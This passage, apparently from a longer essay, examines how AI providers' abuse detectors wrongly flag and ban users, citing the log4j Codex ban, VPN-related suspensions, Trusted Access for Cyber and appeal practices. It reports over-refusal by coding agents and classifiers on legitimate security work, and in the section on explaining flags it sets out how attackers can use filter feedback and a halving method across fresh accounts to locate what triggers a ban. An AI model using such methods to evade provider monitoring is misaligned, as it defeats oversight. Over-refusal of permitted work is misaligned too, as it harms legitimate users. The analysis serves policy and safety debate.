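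OpenAI also recognised that identity verification wouldn't suit everyone. It planned to move from account-level checks to checks on individual requests "in most cases". In June it was still describing extra checks that could cover a whole account, so the plan either took more than four months to carry out or allowed for exceptions.

Complaints continued after February. Vaughan's blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* describes a developer whom the classifier flagged in April during routine work on the user interface of their own software. Someone from OpenAI thanked the developer and said the report would help tune the classifier, but did not confirm that the flag was a mistake.

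### A researcher banned for "Cyber Abuse"

In the best-documented mistake, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j on 23 October 2026. Around 21 October, log4j had published posts about taking full control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. OpenAI's email cited only "Cyber Abuse" and included a button to appeal, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản* (2026), a Vietnamese press report.

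log4j claimed to have lost about $500, along with a number of saved-up resets of the account's usage limits. log4j denied ever using OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities, but had used them for reverse engineering, which means taking finished software apart to see how it works.

The international technology press was reporting the ban by 25 October, when *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* (Borja, 2026) covered the television and its owner. The next day Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, responded to the wider complaints about Codex. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he wrote that people shouldn't lose their accounts simply for reverse engineering devices. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing the problem.

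On 3 November, 11 days after the ban, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored full access, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The admission is public only through that screenshot, but it fits what Gogineni had written, and there is little reason to doubt it.

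The trigger for the ban is much less clear. Some reports treat the television as the cause, but log4j's post about the ban didn't mention it. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, OpenAI hadn't confirmed by 28 October which activity it had flagged. OpenAI's apology email didn't mention reverse engineering. A new reverse engineering project could easily cause a burst of activity and a change of subject, but a filter could also have flagged a single prompt. The case therefore confirms that OpenAI banned an innocent user, but not that an account-level signal was responsible.

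log4j also had an unusual amount of publicity. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* dates the first reports of Codex bans to 12 October, and it isn't known how many of the others got their accounts back.

### Cases that rest on the user's word

More complaints about ChatGPT followed within days of log4j's return. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a Russian press report, describes people who suddenly lost access, some of whom paid $200 a month. One suspected the cause was connecting through VPN servers in different countries. Another complained that OpenAI had linked them to an account it had closed earlier. OpenAI may have correctly recognised a banned user, or it may have made the kind of false match that becomes common when a provider compares millions of accounts. It hadn't explained the complaints or given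 any figures, so nobody outside the company could tell how many of these bans were mistakes.

Claude users had made similar complaints about VPNs in October. But they mostly reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, refused reverse engineering requests, and the only reports of bans related to reverse engineering concerned OpenAI.

Remote work, like using a VPN, may get innocent users flagged. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, a developer describes using ChatGPT and Codex on a home computer while remotely controlling an office computer. OpenAI then suspended the account. The developer guesses that it was flagged for sharing because it appeared to be active in two places. This is plausible, since OpenAI lists an unusual number of simultaneous sessions among its grounds for a security alert.

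The developer asks OpenAI to look at more of the account's history, arguing that months of the same projects, devices and habits would point to a single user. This is a good argument, because account data can clear people as well as incriminate them, and a detector that uses only the last few logins leaves out most of the evidence that could help an innocent user. A long, steady history makes account sharing less likely, though it doesn't rule out that the account was stolen last week.

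In February 2026, Google restricted people who used its models through third-party agents, on the ground that this broke its terms of use. Someone can break such terms without attempting a jailbreak, so a provider shouldn't count these users as false positives of its jailbreak detector or use their accounts as examples of jailbreakers when it trains one. The consequences can still be serious, since Google may restrict a Gemini user after repeated violations, and in some cases this affects the person's whole Google account.

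Users have also compiled unverified lists of hidden "trust scores" that providers supposedly assign to accounts. The lists have some basis, because OpenAI does track the risk level of accounts. The blogger thezvi reports this in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, citing the model's system card, OpenAI's report on its tests and safeguards. The same post says that people who often use capabilities with both defensive and offensive uses will have to verify their identity. None of this supports the lists' claims about how OpenAI calculates a score.

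### Who bears the errors

The average false-positive rate can be very low even when a small group gets most of the false flags. Here is an invented example with a million innocent users.

| | Users | False-positive rate | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 0.2% | 1,960 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 5,960 |

Security professionals are 2% of the users here and get two-thirds of the false flags. So OpenAI could be right that its measures affect very little traffic, even if a security team finds the product nearly unusable.

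The rates at which security professionals are falsely flagged don't seem to be public. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, counts at least ten substantial complaints about false flags on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July, and concludes that the errors fall disproportionately on security staff and infrastructure engineers. This is probably true, since people who defend a system and people who attack it use much the same vocabulary. But ten complaints can't establish it, because we don't know how many security engineers worked without interruption, or how many people in other jobs were flagged and didn't know where to complain.

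According to CafeF, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model for approved users, completed 95% of advanced security requests in one of OpenAI's internal tests, such as combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and presumably refused many of the rest on purpose. The test didn't measure how many accounts are flagged, but a professional who keeps making such requests from an ordinary account will be refused often, and repeated refusals are one of the better signs of a jailbreak attempt.

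How a detector uses account history matters a lot for innocent users. Ten years of work count against a security researcher if the detector adds up flags, but in their favour if it measures topic drift, because another question about malware is nothing new for that account. A provider could compare the number of flags with what is normal for that person, but a patient attacker who has been collecting flags for months would then also look normal.

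The evidence on wrongly flagged biologists is mostly indirect. Xin and colleagues found that filters struggle with innocent questions on dangerous subjects, but they tested prompts rather than people. Anthropic's biology cases show that intent is hard to judge even after an investigation. Neither source gives the share of biologists whom a provider wrongly flags.

The LinkedIn study by Freeman and colleagues gives some idea of how often travellers might be flagged, though on a different service. A rule that challenged every login from a country new to the account would have challenged roughly one legitimate login in 27. VPN users might trigger it more often, because they can appear to change country without leaving home. OpenAI doesn't treat VPN use alone as proof of a violation, according to the Russian report, but it warns that access from an unsupported country can lead to a block.

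People who share accounts bear some of the errors too, though OpenAI hasn't said how often sharing sets off its security alerts.

New users have no past activity to judge them by, so a provider may have to compare them with other people. If most new accounts in a region belong to resellers, an honest new user there will look suspicious from the start. This is an inference from how the detectors work, and nobody seems to have measured it on a chat service.

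None of the users in these complaints named a long absence as the cause of their ban, which is weak evidence that providers rarely act on dormancy alone. But users can only guess why they were banned, and few would suspect an absence.

### Whether to explain a flag

In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes building a tool that let users and administrators export account records from the developer's own software. Codex wrote the code without objecting. About a day later, OpenAI sent an automated warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI upheld the warning without saying which prompt had caused it, which rule it was based on or what to avoid in future.

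The developer wants OpenAI to provide those three things, and doesn't ask for weaker safeguards. The case for this is strong, because people can't defend themselves against, or learn from, an accusation they have to guess at. Someone who doesn't know what was wrong with an export tool may start avoiding backups, logins and anything else that sounds similar. The provider also loses information when it withholds the flagged conversation, because the account's owner may have a simple explanation. If a thief was using the pesticide account, its owner could look at the 60 prompts and reply that they were sent while the owner was asleep.

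The providers' best argument is that an explanation also helps people who are trying to get round the detector. In an experiment by Xin and colleagues, an automated attack succeeded about three times as often once it took the filter's verdict into account, which gives some idea of how much an explanation might help. An attacker who learns which prompt triggered a warning, and why, needs fewer attempts to find one that doesn't. Many people are also able to use such hints. In a competition to find jailbreaks that work on many different requests, entrants found six complete and 14 partial ones for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to thezvi.

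Keeping the reason for a ban secret protects a provider less when the attacker can experiment. Suppose a provider bans an account because of one of its 200 conversations and doesn't reveal which. An attacker can repeat half of the conversations on a new account, see whether the provider bans it, and keep halving the list until one conversation is left. This takes at most eight rounds, so the secrecy delays the attacker by up to 40 days if each new account takes five days to get, but only up to eight hours if each takes an hour. An innocent user with one account can't run this test, so when new accounts are quick to get, the secrecy mostly hurts innocent users.

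This reasoning assumes that one conversation caused the ban. It works much less well against a detector that adds up evidence from many sessions, because half of the list may not be enough to trigger it, whichever half is used. Providers therefore have a better reason to hide thresholds and the weights of account-level signals than to hide which conversations they found objectionable.

It seems reasonable for a provider to tell the user by default which conversation and rule led to the flag, while withholding the score, weights and threshold. It could make an exception for subjects such as biological weapons, where even a small hint might be dangerous. In the case of the export tool, the explanation seems unlikely to help an attacker. Someone who appears to work for OpenAI replied in the thread that the suggestion to give clearer information about triggers was useful feedback. They said they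 would share it with the team but had no timeline.

Clearer rules would also help, and OpenAI could publish them without revealing anything about a detector. On 24 October a user asked OpenAI to state whether people may analyse and take control of their own devices with an ordinary account, or need approval first. A published answer would have helped other owners of smart televisions know whether they needed approval.

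### Verified access for professionals

OpenAI's main remedy for security professionals is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it announced on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to break into it. OpenAI admits that restrictions have made good-faith work harder in the past because of this ambiguity. The programme aims to resolve some of it by finding out who is asking.

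Individuals verify their identity online, and companies can request access for a whole team. Vaughan complains that each team member needs separate verification, but OpenAI's documentation contradicts this, at least for companies with an OpenAI representative. OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer refusals from the classifiers when they analyse malware, reverse engineer software or test whether a fix has worked. Requests for help stealing credentials or hiding inside a system are still blocked.

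Verification should improve precision, because confirmed security staff are presumably less likely than anonymous users to be attackers. But it doesn't establish a user's intent, and it doesn't cover everyone. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approval doesn't remove all safeguards, guarantee access to every specialist model, or authorise work on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test. Work on log4j's television would have met the ownership requirement, though it isn't known whether log4j had applied for approval.

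The people the programme is meant to help have to hand over identity documents. According to Vaughan, they must also show that they have a professional security role, which would exclude a hobbyist or a student. Vaughan also cites users who waited weeks for approval, and one whose attempt to verify was blocked by a false flag. These are users' reports, but the last problem matters because a remedy that depends on the same classifier that wrongly flagged users can fail for the people who need it.

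A verified account is also more attractive to a thief, because it gets fewer refusals. According to Vaughan, OpenAI has required members to switch on its stronger login protection since June, which should help. A verified account that becomes active again after months of silence seems a good candidate for another identity check. This would be a small burden, because the owner has already passed one.

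Some researchers will switch to other models. Matt Brown, a security consultant quoted by IBTimes UK, had run into similar restrictions and was encouraged to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3, which people can download and run themselves, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. Attackers can switch too. If the provider's restrictions drive away more honest researchers than attackers, attackers will make up a larger share of its remaining security users, and the next mistaken flag will look more justified than it should.

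### Smaller and shorter restrictions

Checking requests one at a time limits the effect of a mistake. If OpenAI wrongly blocks one question about malware, the same person can still get help with a cover letter. The user also sees the problem at once and knows what caused it, whereas the developer of the export tool had to work out the cause from a warning that arrived a day later.

An update to Codex shows that this kind of check can also go badly wrong. On 9 July, OpenAI changed the instructions for Guardian, a program that reviews what the agent is about to do. According to Vaughan, Guardian then mistook routine uploads of code to private storage for data theft. OpenAI restored the old version on 13 July and described the problem as a "prompting regression" in its release notes, which Vaughan quotes. Of the cases here, only log4j's comes closer to being confirmed by a provider. OpenAI fixed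 the fault within four days, probably because many people could see it immediately.

A provider that judges each request on its own will miss many jailbreak attempts spread over several sessions. A reasonable compromise is to use the account's history to decide which requests to check more carefully, but to block a request only if it proves harmful when reviewed afresh in context. An innocent user with a suspicious history would then face a delay but would not lose the account.

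Temporary measures also reduce the damage, because they end even if nobody admits a mistake. If log4j had lost access for only seven days, as apparently happens with OpenAI's cybersecurity models, the researcher would have been back four days sooner, without an apology or press coverage. An attacker would also be back after a week, so temporary measures work best when the provider watches the account more closely afterwards, and they don't suit the most dangerous cases.

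A provider can also ask the user for an explanation before it blocks an account. Microsoft usually gives business customers a chance to explain, but a person with a consumer account may learn of a problem only when the login fails. Asking first gives a real attacker a few more days, but the provider can limit the harm by applying extra checks while it waits for a reply.

### Appeals, human review and audits

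An appeal helps only if somebody looks at the case again. One ChatGPT user in the Russian report, who claimed to have paid for the service for about four years, described two automatic rejections, one after several minutes and one after about a minute. Others described receiving form letters within an hour. CafeF mentions someone who got an account back about 20 minutes after appealing repeatedly. Nobody has verified these stories. If they are accurate, a person can hardly have read months of history in a minute, and it is worrying that repeated appeals can change the result.

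Human review costs more, exposes private conversations to staff, and can still be wrong. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, as quoted by thezvi, experts may disagree on how to label borderline cases even when they use the same categories. Review should help most when the reviewer sees the user's ordinary history as well as the flagged prompts, and doesn't know what the first reviewer decided.

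OpenAI had published no figures on bans like log4j's, according to CafeF. Figures for successful appeals would be useful but easy to misread. In the earlier invented example, the stricter detector flags 800 attackers and 999 innocent users. Suppose that the provider bans them all, and that half of the innocent users and a tenth of the attackers appeal. The reviewers reverse half of the mistaken bans appealed to them and don't let any attacker back in.

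| | Attackers | Innocent users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 800 | 999 | 1,799 |
| Appealed | 80 | 500 | 580 |
| Reinstated | 0 | 250 | 250 |

Although 56% of the provider's bans were wrong, it could truthfully announce that it had reversed only 14% of all bans. About 750 innocent users would still be locked out, two-thirds of whom had never appealed.

A random audit of bans avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who complains. If the provider thoroughly investigated 200 of the 1,799 bans, chosen at random, it could estimate the share of wrongful bans to within about seven percentage points. This would take much less work than the roughly 10,000 reviews that a looser detector might require, and an outside auditor could do it.

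Auditing unflagged accounts shows how many attackers the detector misses. It helps innocent users indirectly, by making a classifier less likely to learn from biased labels that everyone who returns after a long break is suspect. But in the earlier example, staff would have to read about 5,000 unflagged accounts to find one attacker, and nearly all of those users would have done nothing to justify the intrusion. A provider could remove names first and have a model do most of the reading, but it would still need to tell its users that an ordinary account may be chosen for review.
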